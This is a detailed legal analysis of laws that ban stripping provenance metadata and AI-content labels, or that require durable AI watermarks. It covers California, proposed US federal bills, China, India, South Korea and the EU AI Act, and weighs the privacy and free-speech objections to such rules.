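The platform rule is section 22757.3.1 of California's Business and Professions Code. AB 853 put the ban on stripping in subdivision (b), and AB 2713 has moved it to subdivision (c). A large online platform must not "knowingly strip" system provenance data or digital signatures from content uploaded to it, distributed by it or downloaded from it, if keeping the data or signatures is technically feasible. The rule contains no mention of copyright, infringement or an intent to deceive, but each of its qualifiers leaves some stripping outside the ban.

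The term "large online platform" covers public social media, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines that distribute content to people who did not help create it and had more than two million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. A messaging service counts only if a user can send content to more than 100 people at once. News websites, online shops and small forums may delete any provenance information, including through the website software that IPTC warns about. The May 2025 version of AB 853 would also have covered web browsers and advertising networks.

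"System provenance data" is information about the type of device, system or service that produced the content, or about the content's authenticity. It must not be "reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". A record that a certain AI model made an image qualifies, but a photographer's name does not. This exclusion protects privacy but weakens the argument from viewers' interests, because a reader deciding whether to trust a picture of a riot may learn more from the name of a known news photographer than from the camera model.

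The ban also protects digital signatures, separately from system provenance data. The Act defines a digital signature as a cryptographic method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the signed information. If a photographer signs a record personally, the ban apparently forbids the platform to strip her signature, although the platform could still delete her name from an ordinary metadata field. This will seldom help photographers, because the signature on a Content Credential normally comes from a camera or a program.

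A detection rule in the same section weakens the defence that a platform did not act "knowingly" because its software processes pictures without anyone looking at them. From January 2027, platforms must detect whether content has provenance data. A platform that complies will have found the data before deleting it, and one that doesn't check will be breaking the detection rule. No court has yet had to decide whether a company "knows" what its software has detected.

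The meaning of "technically feasible" is also unclear. Any platform could in principle install software that writes a new Content Credential for a resized picture. A platform might reply that the test concerns the systems it already has, or that the change would cost too much. The rule does not mention cost. SB 942 originally required AI companies to include information in their marks only where doing so was "technically feasible and reasonable", so the legislature knew how to allow for expense.

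Finally, the rule protects only data in a format that complies or works with "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. The Act names no standard. Content Credentials seem most likely to qualify, and Exif and IPTC metadata probably meet the format test too. An invisible watermark that only its owner's detector can read probably does not, so the rule would not stop a platform from destroying it.

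The section does not restrict ordinary users. A person who deletes a credential from an AI image before uploading it does not break the platform rule, and neither does the platform, which never received the credential. An earlier version of AB 853 came closer to addressing this problem. The Senate committee's analysis shows that the earlier version would have forbidden software companies to offer a tool designed for the "primary purpose" of removing hidden disclosures. That version would also have banned platforms from stripping provenance information, even unknowingly. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, contains no ban on tools and adds the words "knowingly" and "to the extent technically feasible".

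### What AB 2713 changed

AB 2713 passed the Assembly by 78 votes to 0 and the Senate by 40 to 0. Its main purpose was to settle a dispute with copyright owners. AB 853 had given platforms three ways to let users inspect provenance data, including letting them download the content with the data attached. Copyright owners complained that these downloads would encourage piracy. Under AB 2713, a platform that chooses the download option provides only the provenance data, in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. The Motion Picture Association and the Recording Industry Association of America supported the bill, and legislative staff recorded no opposition.

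The act also extended the ban on stripping to downloads. Under the 2025 wording, a platform could have kept a picture's credential on its site but removed it from the copy that a user saved. That would have defeated much of the ban's purpose, since people often save a picture from one platform and post it on another.

Under AB 2713, platforms must now look for provenance data that is "otherwise associated with" content, as well as data embedded in it or attached to it. This seems to cover Content Credentials that software can recover from an online repository through an invisible watermark. If so, deleting the embedded credential may not hide a picture's origin. However, AB 2713 does not require platforms to act on data outside the widely adopted standards, and it does not define how far they must search. The duties to detect and display data also explicitly do not oblige platforms to keep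 or show personal information.

### Penalties and enforcers in California

The penalty for a violation is $5,000. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue to collect it, and they also recover their legal costs if they win. Photographers and deceived viewers cannot sue for the penalty. An early draft of AB 2713 would have raised it to $5,500, but legislators dropped the increase.

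For AI companies, platforms and camera makers, each day of violation counts separately. One continuing violation would cost $1.825 million over a year, a small sum for a company with millions of users. The total could be much larger if a court treated every stripped picture as its own violation, since 1,000 pictures would then cost $5 million. The Act does not specify how to count violations in that case. Public enforcement avoids the pressure to settle private lawsuits that worries supporters of the narrow view of section 1202, but it relies on officials who have many other laws to enforce.

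### The COPIED Act

The U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (COPIED Act) proposes the widest federal ban on removing provenance information. Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the bill on 9 April 2025. It would protect "content provenance information", which it defines as state-of-the-art, machine-readable information about the origin and history of digital content. The bill would not require anyone to attach this information. Companies that sell tools for creating AI content would have to let users add it and, if a user did, take reasonable steps to make it hard to remove.

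The bill contains separate bans for people in general and for large platforms. The general ban would make it illegal to knowingly remove, alter or disable provenance information "in furtherance of an unfair or deceptive act or practice" that affects commerce. A landlord who deleted the credential from an AI-generated picture of a flat and used the picture to attract tenants would probably be liable. A student who did the same to fool classmates probably would not, because nothing is for sale.

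The bill would ban large platforms from removing or disabling provenance information, or separating it from the content so that users cannot reach it, whether or not they act knowingly or deceptively. The only exception is for limited research into the platform's own security. The ban would apply to websites and apps with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or at least 25 million monthly active users in three of the previous 12 months. It is much stricter than California's rule, because a platform could not defend itself by saying its software dropped the data automatically or that keeping it was not feasible.

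The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and state attorneys general could bring cases, as could anyone who owns "covered content" with provenance information attached. Owners could recover their actual losses and legal costs, and would have four years to sue from the time they discovered or should have discovered the violation. The bill is less attractive to photographers than section 1202 because it offers no fixed sum per violation, and it is hard to prove what one lost credential cost.

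The bill is meant to protect content owners as well as viewers. It defines "covered content" as a digital version of any work of authorship that copyright law recognises, so the right to sue depends partly on copyright even though the ban does not require infringement. The bill would also forbid anyone to use such content commercially for AI training without the owner's consent if it has provenance information, or if they should know that someone unlawfully removed it. In material from the Senate Commerce Committee, Heinrich says the bill would help to fight deceptive AI content and protect journalists and artists from unauthorised use of their work by AI systems. The training rule would give owners a strong reason to attach provenance information, but it is also likely to make AI companies oppose the whole bill.

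The bill has not become law. As of June 2026, Congress Docket (2025), a site that tracks legislation, listed no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Blackburn has since included a title on the same subject in a much broader Senate AI bill, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*.

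### The AI Labeling Act

A newer federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), focuses on AI content and the tools for disguising it. Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 June 2026. Warner called it a "disclosure and anti-circumvention model" in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's press release *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026).

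AI companies would have to put a visible label and a machine-readable disclosure on covered content. Platforms could not tamper with or remove the machine-readable disclosure, including when content moves to another platform. As in the COPIED Act, the platform ban would have no knowledge requirement, but the FTC could create exceptions.

The bill's ban on tools resembles the DMCA's ban on devices for breaking copy protection. It would cover a person who deliberately makes or offers a tool designed and promoted mainly for removing the required disclosures, if the person intends to deceive people about where content came from or is substantially likely to do so. It would also cover tools that have little other use and are promoted for removal, and tools that are marketed for removal with an intent to deceive. It would not cover an ordinary photo editor, although anyone can use one to crop out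 a label. Researchers acting in good faith could remove disclosures to test how robust they are.

The bill would not ban individuals outright from removing provenance information. It would forbid them to add provenance information they know is false if doing so is likely to deceive someone. It would also forbid them to help hide the circumvention of a disclosure by knowingly distributing AI content without that disclosure, but only if they do so "for financial benefit". It would not cover someone who deletes a label and posts the picture for amusement or to influence an election, unless they gained financially.

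The federal attorney general and the states could enforce these prohibitions, with damages of up to $2,500 per act of circumvention, device or service, or up to $25,000 per violation. AI companies and platforms could also sue people who harmed them by breaking the rules on their systems, but the viewers the bill is meant to benefit could not sue.

### China, India and South Korea

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, contain the broadest ban described here. Under Article 10, no organisation or individual may "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels that the Measures require. The article also forbids providing tools or services that help others do so. It therefore covers ordinary users and sellers of label removers, neither of whom California's law covers.

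The ban supports a wider set of labeling rules. AI services must add visible labels to content that could mislead the public, and must put a hidden label in the file's metadata that marks the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code. Platforms check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the content to be artificial, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but they detect signs of AI, they mark it as suspected. Users must declare AI content when they post it, so a person who strips a label and posts the picture without a declaration can break both the ban and the declaration rule.

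The Measures do not define "maliciously". An earlier set of Chinese rules, in force since January 2023, forbade people to delete such labels by technical means and did not mention malice. The newer wording appears to exempt someone whose software drops metadata by accident. It is less clear whether it exempts someone who deliberately crops out an ugly label with no wish to mislead. A user can also lawfully avoid the visible label by asking the AI service for a copy without one, if the service explains the user's labelling duties and keeps a record of the recipient for at least six months. The internet regulator, the telecommunications and broadcasting authorities and the police share enforcement, and other laws set the penalties.

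India took a different approach in its amended rules for online intermediaries, which took effect on 20 February 2026. The rules cover realistic audio and visual content that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Services that let users create or share such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar record with a unique identifier. They must not "enable the modification, suppression or removal" of the label, metadata or identifier. A service can breach this duty without knowledge or malice. The duty would presumably stop an image generator from offering a button that deletes the label, but it does not directly forbid users from cropping the label out with other software.

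Large social media services, with at least five million registered users in India, must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the content they confirm is synthetic. The rules do not set a fine, but a service that fails to comply risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post, which could cost far more than California's $5,000 penalty.

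South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to label the output of generative AI but does not forbid others to remove the labels. In December 2025, the government announced plans for a further law that would bar users from removing or tampering with the labels. The EU's AI Act likewise puts its duties on those who make and use AI systems.

### The rules compared

| | Who must comply | Banned act | Knowledge needed | Removal tools | Who enforces |
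|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, from 2027 | Large online platforms | Stripping system provenance data or digital signatures | Must act knowingly | Not covered | State attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel |
| COPIED Act (bill), general ban | Anyone | Removing, altering or disabling content provenance information | Must act knowingly, to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice | Not covered | FTC, states, owners of the content |
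| COPIED Act (bill), platform ban | Platforms above a revenue or user threshold | The same, or separating the information so that users cannot reach it | None | Not covered | FTC, states, owners of the content |
| AI Labeling Act (bill), general bans | Anyone | Adding false disclosures, or distributing AI content without its disclosure for financial benefit | Must act knowingly | Covered, if people design, promote or market them for removal | US attorney general, states, AI companies and platforms that suffer harm |
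| AI Labeling Act (bill), platform ban | Covered online platforms | Removing or tampering with machine-readable AI disclosures | None | See general bans | FTC |
| China | Anyone | Deleting, altering, forging or concealing AI labels | Must act maliciously | Covered | Internet, telecommunications, broadcasting and police authorities |
| India | Services that let users create or share synthetic content | Enabling the change or removal of labels, metadata or identifiers | None | Covers only what these services themselves enable | No fixed fine, but the service can lose its immunity |

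### The photographer's upload and the flooded street

In case A, a platform's software resizes the photographer's lightning picture and drops all its metadata. California's rule will not protect her name, copyright notice or licence terms, because they identify a person or state her conditions rather than describe a device or system. It may protect less important data in the same file, such as any camera model in the Exif metadata, because that describes the type of device that took the picture and is in a widely adopted format. From January 2027, a large platform that knowingly deletes all the metadata could be liable for removing the camera model but not the photographer's name.

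She would do better under the COPIED Act if it became law. A large platform would be liable without proof of knowledge, and she could sue because she owns the photograph. Her difficulty would be meeting the definition of content provenance information. Ordinary IPTC fields are machine-readable, but they long predate Content Credentials, and a platform would argue that they are not "state-of-the-art". They also identify who made the picture but record little of its history. A signed credential from her camera would fit the definition far better. The AI Labeling Act and the Chinese and Indian rules would not help her, because no AI system made the picture.

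In case D, a user crops the "AI-generated" label out of a picture of a flooded street, saves a copy without its Content Credential and posts it. The user has broken no rule in the Act. California law requires the company that made the generator to embed a hidden disclosure that is extremely difficult to remove, so the fact that the user could remove the credential might raise questions about whether the company complied. The platform has no embedded data to preserve in the stripped copy, although from January 2027 it may have to look for a stored record if a watermark in the picture still points to one.

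Under the COPIED Act, liability would depend on the user's purpose. Using the picture to collect donations for invented flood victims would be a deceptive commercial practice, but posting it as a prank probably would not. Even in the donation case, only the FTC and the states would clearly have a claim, because a picture made entirely by AI may have no owner who could sue. The AI Labeling Act would also cover the fake appeal, because the user gains financially, but not the prank.

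In China, the user would have broken the duty to declare AI content when posting it, whatever the motive, and also the ban on removal if the authorities considered the deletion malicious. In India, a large platform would have to ask the user whether the picture was synthetic. If the user lied, the main remaining safeguard would be the platform's own checks, which would have to work without the label and credential the user had removed.

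## The case for requiring AI companies to make marks that last

To enforce a ban on stripping provenance information, authorities must find out who removed it, and under some bans they must also prove that the person acted knowingly or maliciously. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires companies that offer AI generators to mark what their systems produce, in a way that survives ordinary handling and, as far as is feasible, deliberate attack. If the marks are durable enough, it matters less whether anyone tries to delete them.

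### Who must mark what

Article 50(2) places the marking duty on "providers" of AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Providers outside the EU must comply too. A company that modifies someone else's generator and offers the result under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

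The duty covers synthetic images, video, audio and text. Providers must both give their output a machine-readable mark and make it possible for people to detect that mark.

Article 50(2) only requires the mark to show that AI generated or manipulated the content. California's hidden disclosure must also identify the company and the system. The European Commission advises providers not to process information about the content's creator when marking it, because the duty concerns how content was made, not who made it. Article 50(2) therefore doesn't help a photographer keep her name on her picture.

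The text of the European Commission's *Article 50* contains three exceptions. Providers need not mark output to the extent that their system:

- assists with standard editing;
- does not substantially alter what the user put in, or its meaning;
- has legal authorisation for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime.

The guidelines require no mark for minor cropping, red-eye removal, blurring faces or colouring a black-and-white picture. They do require one for removing a person from a photograph if that changes what the picture means. The guidelines also exclude source code, very short text and some internal industrial uses.

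### The separate duty to label deepfakes

Article 50(4) requires "deployers", people and organisations that use AI systems for professional purposes, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, "existing" includes things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of a flooded street may qualify even if the street doesn't exist.

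Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a less intrusive disclosure is enough.

The disclosure duty in Article 50(4) comes closest to penalising the removal of a label. An advertising agency breaks it by generating a deepfake, cropping off the "AI-generated" label and publishing the picture without any other disclosure. The offence is the missing disclosure, so the agency would have committed it even if the picture had never had a label. Someone who makes a deepfake privately and posts it on social media has no such duty, unless they regularly earn money from the activity or otherwise act professionally.

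### When the duty began, and the status of the Code of Practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment added Article 111(4), reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). That extension has ended, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. The extension never applied to the deepfake duty.

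Nobody has to mark content generated before 2 August, so many unmarked AI images will stay in circulation even if every provider obeys the law. A missing mark will therefore not prove that a picture is real.

A voluntary code of practice gives providers one way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July and that the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, endorsed this finding the next day. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but authorities will focus on whether signatories have carried out its measures.

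By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Midjourney, which makes a well-known image generator, is not on the list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duty but must show that they comply in another way, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the Code. They can also expect more requests for information.

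### What makes a mark good enough

Article 50(2) requires technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". In the Commission's reading:

- an effective solution lets people tell the system's output from other content;
- a reliable one identifies that output accurately under normal conditions;
- a robust one still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks;
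- interoperable solutions work together, so that people can detect AI content whichever marking technique the provider used.

Providers must meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. They do not have to invent better watermarks than those available. But feasibility does not depend on the individual company's resources, and providers must update their marks as the technology improves.

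*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns these general terms into specific measures. It concludes that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for images, video and audio, so signatories must use at least digitally signed metadata recording that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and an invisible watermark. The metadata is easier for other companies' software to read, and the watermark is a backup if the metadata is lost. Providers may add fingerprints or logs of their output, but these are not enough by themselves.

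A single layer of marking is acceptable in two situations. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text needs neither. A product such as a car's navigation system may also use one layer if its output cannot leave the device.

The Code's robustness measure covers compression, screenshots, cropping, resizing, rotation, and printing followed by scanning. Signatories must also assess how well their marks resist attempts to copy, remove or alter them, including by regenerating the content. The measure does not specify how often a mark must survive these changes and attacks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against internal ones and industry practice, so a provider has considerable influence over the standard it uses to judge its own marks, though authorities can review the results.

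Reading the marks is also still awkward, because someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' tools. Signatories must offer a detector, generally free of charge, but they have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a shared detector, a common method for routing queries, a public signal in the content that identifies the right detector, or something comparable.

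### Marks in uploaded files, and terms of use that forbid removal

Two of the Code's measures directly address stripping. The first covers files that users give an AI system. For example, if a user uploads an image with a metadata mark and asks the system to change the background, the provider must make its best efforts to keep the mark. It must not intentionally remove or alter the mark, to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible and the mark follows an open standard. Providers may still change metadata to keep it accurate, or for security audits and research.

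This measure offers limited protection. It covers metadata but not watermarks. It applies when a system turns an input into an output, which describes a user's upload better than the copying of millions of pictures for training. It would therefore probably not help the photographer in case B. The measure is also part of a commitment about marking AI content, and it is unclear whether a photographer's name in an IPTC field counts as a "metadata marking".

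Under the second measure, signatories must use their terms of use or the system's documentation to ban intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks, with the same exceptions. Bontcheva and colleagues want the ban to cover users and "any other third party", although a contract normally binds only those who agree to it. An AI company could close the account of a customer who strips its marks, but it would have no contract to enforce against a stranger who strips them from a picture found online. The Code accepts that providers cannot guarantee compliance by others and does not hold them responsible for it.

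Signatories also promise not to sell, offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. The promise does not bind the businesses most likely to sell such tools, since they have little reason to sign.

### Who is liable when a mark disappears

Article 50 does not forbid anyone to strip a mark. The European Commission says that platforms, broadcasters and others who only pass on AI content are not deployers and are not "responsible and liable under the AI Act", though it "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks. A platform that runs its own image generator must mark that generator's output, but it has no duty under Article 50 to keep the marks on images from other companies' systems.

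Other EU laws fill little of this gap. The copyright directive's ban on removal protects only information from rightholders, and applies only when the removal is linked to infringement. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk that AI-generated disinformation will affect elections. A platform might keep marks because they can help it do this, but the duty does not prohibit deleting any particular mark.

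In Case D, for example, a user crops the label off an AI picture of a flooded street and deletes its Content Credential. Suppose the AI company has signed the Code and the user is a private person posting for amusement. The user breaks no duty under the AI Act, though deleting the credential may breach the company's terms of use. The platform does not have to look for a mark. The invisible watermark should still be in the picture, and if a small crop has destroyed it, the authorities could ask whether the company's marks are robust enough.

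A provider that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than California's $5,000 a day. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office is also solely responsible for AI systems within very large platforms and search engines. This probably puts many of the best-known generators under one regulator. The AI Office can order a company to comply and impose daily penalty payments until it does. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities.

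### Open-weight models

Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models, which lets anyone run them on their own computers. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its rules, but not from Article 50, so a company that offers a complete open-source image generator must mark its output like any other provider.

The European Commission treats a model published by itself as a component of an AI system, so it encourages the developer to build in marking but does not require it. A company that later turns the model into an app takes on the duty to mark. A private person who runs the model at home probably does not, and the authorities would be unlikely to find out anyway. If marking is a separate step in the software, that person can often delete the step.

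The drafters considered a stricter approach. In the first draft, from December 2025, they expected model developers to implement marking before release, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They relaxed these obligations in the second draft, in March 2026, as Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported. The final Code only encourages model-level marking.

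WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works on video evidence, objected that "motivated disinformation actors" would face "zero friction" under the second draft. It proposed that developers build marking into their models during training, that people who adapt a model preserve the marking where feasible, and that websites make sure the models they host keep or gain it. California's rule for download sites, which starts in 2027, resembles the last part of this proposal. These measures would help with casual users but would not affect unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

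### Duties on makers and duties on removers

The best argument for the EU's design is that it places duties on relatively few parties, who are easy to identify. Millions of people can strip a mark, often anonymously and from another country, but far fewer companies run the popular generators. A regulator can test a company's marks without investigating any user or proving anyone's state of mind. For example, it can generate a thousand pictures, compress and crop them, and count how many the detector still recognises. If a new removal method becomes common, a company can protect all its future output by improving one system. Cooperation between companies could strengthen this effect. In a passage on Google's SynthID watermark, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google has partnered with to promote trust across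 platforms.

The best argument against the design is that the mark has no legal protection of its own once the content leaves the provider. Suppose a provider uses the best available watermark, a private user removes it with another AI tool, and a platform then deletes the metadata. The provider has done all that was feasible, the user is outside the Act, and the platform was only encouraged to keep the metadata. The picture circulates without a mark, and nobody has broken Article 50. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* similarly finds that the Code offers "limited comfort" about what happens to marks on online platforms.

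Even if a mark survives, viewers may not see it. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to inform people by the time of their "first interaction or exposure". For hidden marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone who wants to check the content opens a detector, but people who suspect nothing will not check. California will require large platforms to look for provenance data and show it to users. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

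| | Duty on makers: EU, Article 50(2) | Duty on removers: California's platform rule and China's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who can break the rule | Providers of AI systems | Large platforms in California, anyone in China |
| What authorities must show | That the marks or detectors fall short | That someone removed the information, knowingly in California or maliciously in China |
| Loss through ordinary processing | Providers must design marks to survive it where feasible | California's rule applies if the platform acts knowingly, China's probably does not apply |
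| Deliberate removal by a private user | No liability | No liability in California, liability in China if malicious |
| AI content that never had a mark | The provider may be liable | There is nothing to remove |
| Ordinary photographs | Not covered | California protects some data about the device, China's ban does not apply |

The EU's approach looks stronger against accidental loss, which a better watermark can often prevent, and against generators that would otherwise produce unmarked content. It is weaker against someone determined to deceive, who can choose a model that doesn't mark its output or attack the mark without risking a penalty under the Act. A ban on removal gives the authorities a way to punish that person, if they can find them. The gap involving large platforms, which are few and identifiable, is easier to close. The EU could require platforms to keep and display any marks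 that reach them intact, without regulating private users.

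## The case against punishing removal

People often remove provenance information for reasons other than deception. A witness may delete the location from a video before giving it to a reporter, and a website may drop metadata so that its pages load faster. Critics say that bans on stripping could punish such people, or stop platforms from protecting them. They also argue that some bans restrict free speech, cost too much to follow, or lead the public to trust unmarked fakes.

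### Privacy and safety

In 2012 a magazine published a photograph of John McAfee, a software entrepreneur on the run from police in Belize, without deleting the coordinates from the file. The coordinates showed that he was in Guatemala. WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* cites his case as a precedent for a risk to human rights activists, who could become targets if they included a location in a signed record by mistake.

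When platforms automatically delete metadata, they protect people who do not know it is there. Suppose the photographer in case A took her lightning picture from her bedroom window, and her camera recorded the coordinates. The software that removes her name also removes the coordinates, which strangers could use to find her home. A law that required platforms to keep all metadata would end that protection.

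Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length from a July 2026 WITNESS report on how Content Credentials could expose people. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs her production software. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced panel where she could turn this off. She sends a clip of a labour dispute to a press freedom group, believing she is anonymous, but the file contains her name.

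Deleting a name does not always hide who made a recording. In another scenario, a human rights organisation submits footage from a war zone without identifying itself, but the credential shows which tool signed the footage. A government can work out who was filming because the organisation uses the same tool openly elsewhere and few others in the region use it. This is a weakness in California's exclusion of data that could identify a user, because a platform handling one file can hardly know what someone could infer by comparing it with hundreds of others.

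Legislators have partly addressed the privacy objection. The first detailed version of AB 853, California's 2025 act on platforms and cameras, would have required platforms to retain any available provenance data. Committee staff warned in an April 2025 analysis for the California Legislature that this could include personal data, and suggested limiting the duty to system data. The final act does so, but it separately protects digital signatures, which leaves a privacy gap for people who sign in their own names. The COPIED Act leaves a larger gap because its platform ban has no exception for personal data.

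Technical measures can also protect privacy. C2PA's standard lets software redact some statements from a credential without discarding the rest. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways to sign anonymously or under a pseudonym. For example, a photographer documenting abuses could show that she works for a certain news agency without revealing, even to the agency, which photographer signed. But these protections depend on the people who build the software. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that although C2PA calls for creators to opt in, products could override its privacy guidance.

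WITNESS does not want to abandon provenance information. According to its *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), the group's associate director said at the report's launch that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure". Most of the harms in the report's scenarios begin when software attaches identifying data, and better defaults would prevent many of them. A ban on stripping adds to these harms only if it stops people, or platforms acting for them, from removing that data. California's ban does not apply to individuals, and China's covers only malicious removal, so under either one the filmmaker could remove her name from her own file if she knew it was there.

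Labels can also reveal a disability. Disability Rights California raised this concern about SB 1000, the 2026 act that rewrote California's marking rules, on behalf of people who speak through AI voice tools because of conditions such as cerebral palsy. A mark could make their own words seem synthetic and disclose their condition. According to Morrison Foerster, when the act's temporary exemption for assistive technology ends in 2029, the hidden disclosure must indicate whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology. This may keep the speaker's words from being taken as synthetic, but it reveals the disability more directly.

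### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. A labelling mandate forces someone to say that AI made a picture. A ban on removing the label can have the same effect on a person who wants to publish the picture without it.

The closest decided case is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), about AB 2839, a California election law that barred people from distributing certain deceptive, digitally altered material about candidates. The law allowed labeled parody, but in a video the label had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris, sued. California argued that the law was narrowly tailored to prevent fraud on voters.

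Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. The required label would have filled Kohls's whole frame and left his video "almost unviewable", according to the ruling as quoted in Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California's Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*. But he thought a spoken disclosure would not necessarily be unduly burdensome, the journalist Ashley Belanger reported. In August 2025 he struck the law down, finding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025).

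Provenance rules differ from AB 2839 in ways that should help them in court. They do not depend on whether a picture is misleading or concerns an election, and a hidden mark covers none of the frame. Much depends on which test a judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws pass.
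- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** applies to some disclosures that businesses must make. The information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome to provide. Most laws pass.

A rule that makes an AI company embed its name and its system's name seems well suited to the *Zauderer* test, but courts have become less willing to apply that test. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports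 had to address politically fraught topics.

California's AB 2013 requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces part of his decision. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public compare products, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he also warned that xAI could still win as the case develops. The decision was on appeal in June 2026.

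Hidden marks are more like these summaries than like the label in *Kohls*, because they state facts about a product and do not require the company to judge anything. The visible label in the proposed federal AI Labeling Act is easier to challenge, especially if it is large or appears on satire. A general ban on individuals removing labels, whatever their purpose, would be the most vulnerable. A satirist who crops "AI-generated" out of a joke is not selling anything, so the state could probably not rely on the commercial speech tests. The COPIED Act avoids most of this problem by limiting its general ban to unfair or deceptive commercial practices. These conclusions are predictions, because none of these cases tested a ban on removing provenance information.

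Platforms have another defence in Section 230, the federal law that protects them from liability for what users post. Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which required platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. The Daily Journal attributes that ruling to constitutional grounds, but according to Particle's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*, it rested solely on Section 230. A platform might argue that California's ban on stripping provenance information also dictates how it publishes other people's content. This argument seems weaker than the one against AB 2655, because a platform can obey the ban without judging or deleting any post.

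### Ordinary editing and cost

In September 2025 a technology-industry coalition urged California's legislators to reject AB 853. Its letter, TechNet's *Floor Alert*, argues that fixed rules could undermine standards that C2PA and others are still developing, and that the state should first see how its 2024 marking law works. It also objects that the bill does not specify who is liable when someone later modifies content, or whether platforms are responsible for content embedded from other sites.

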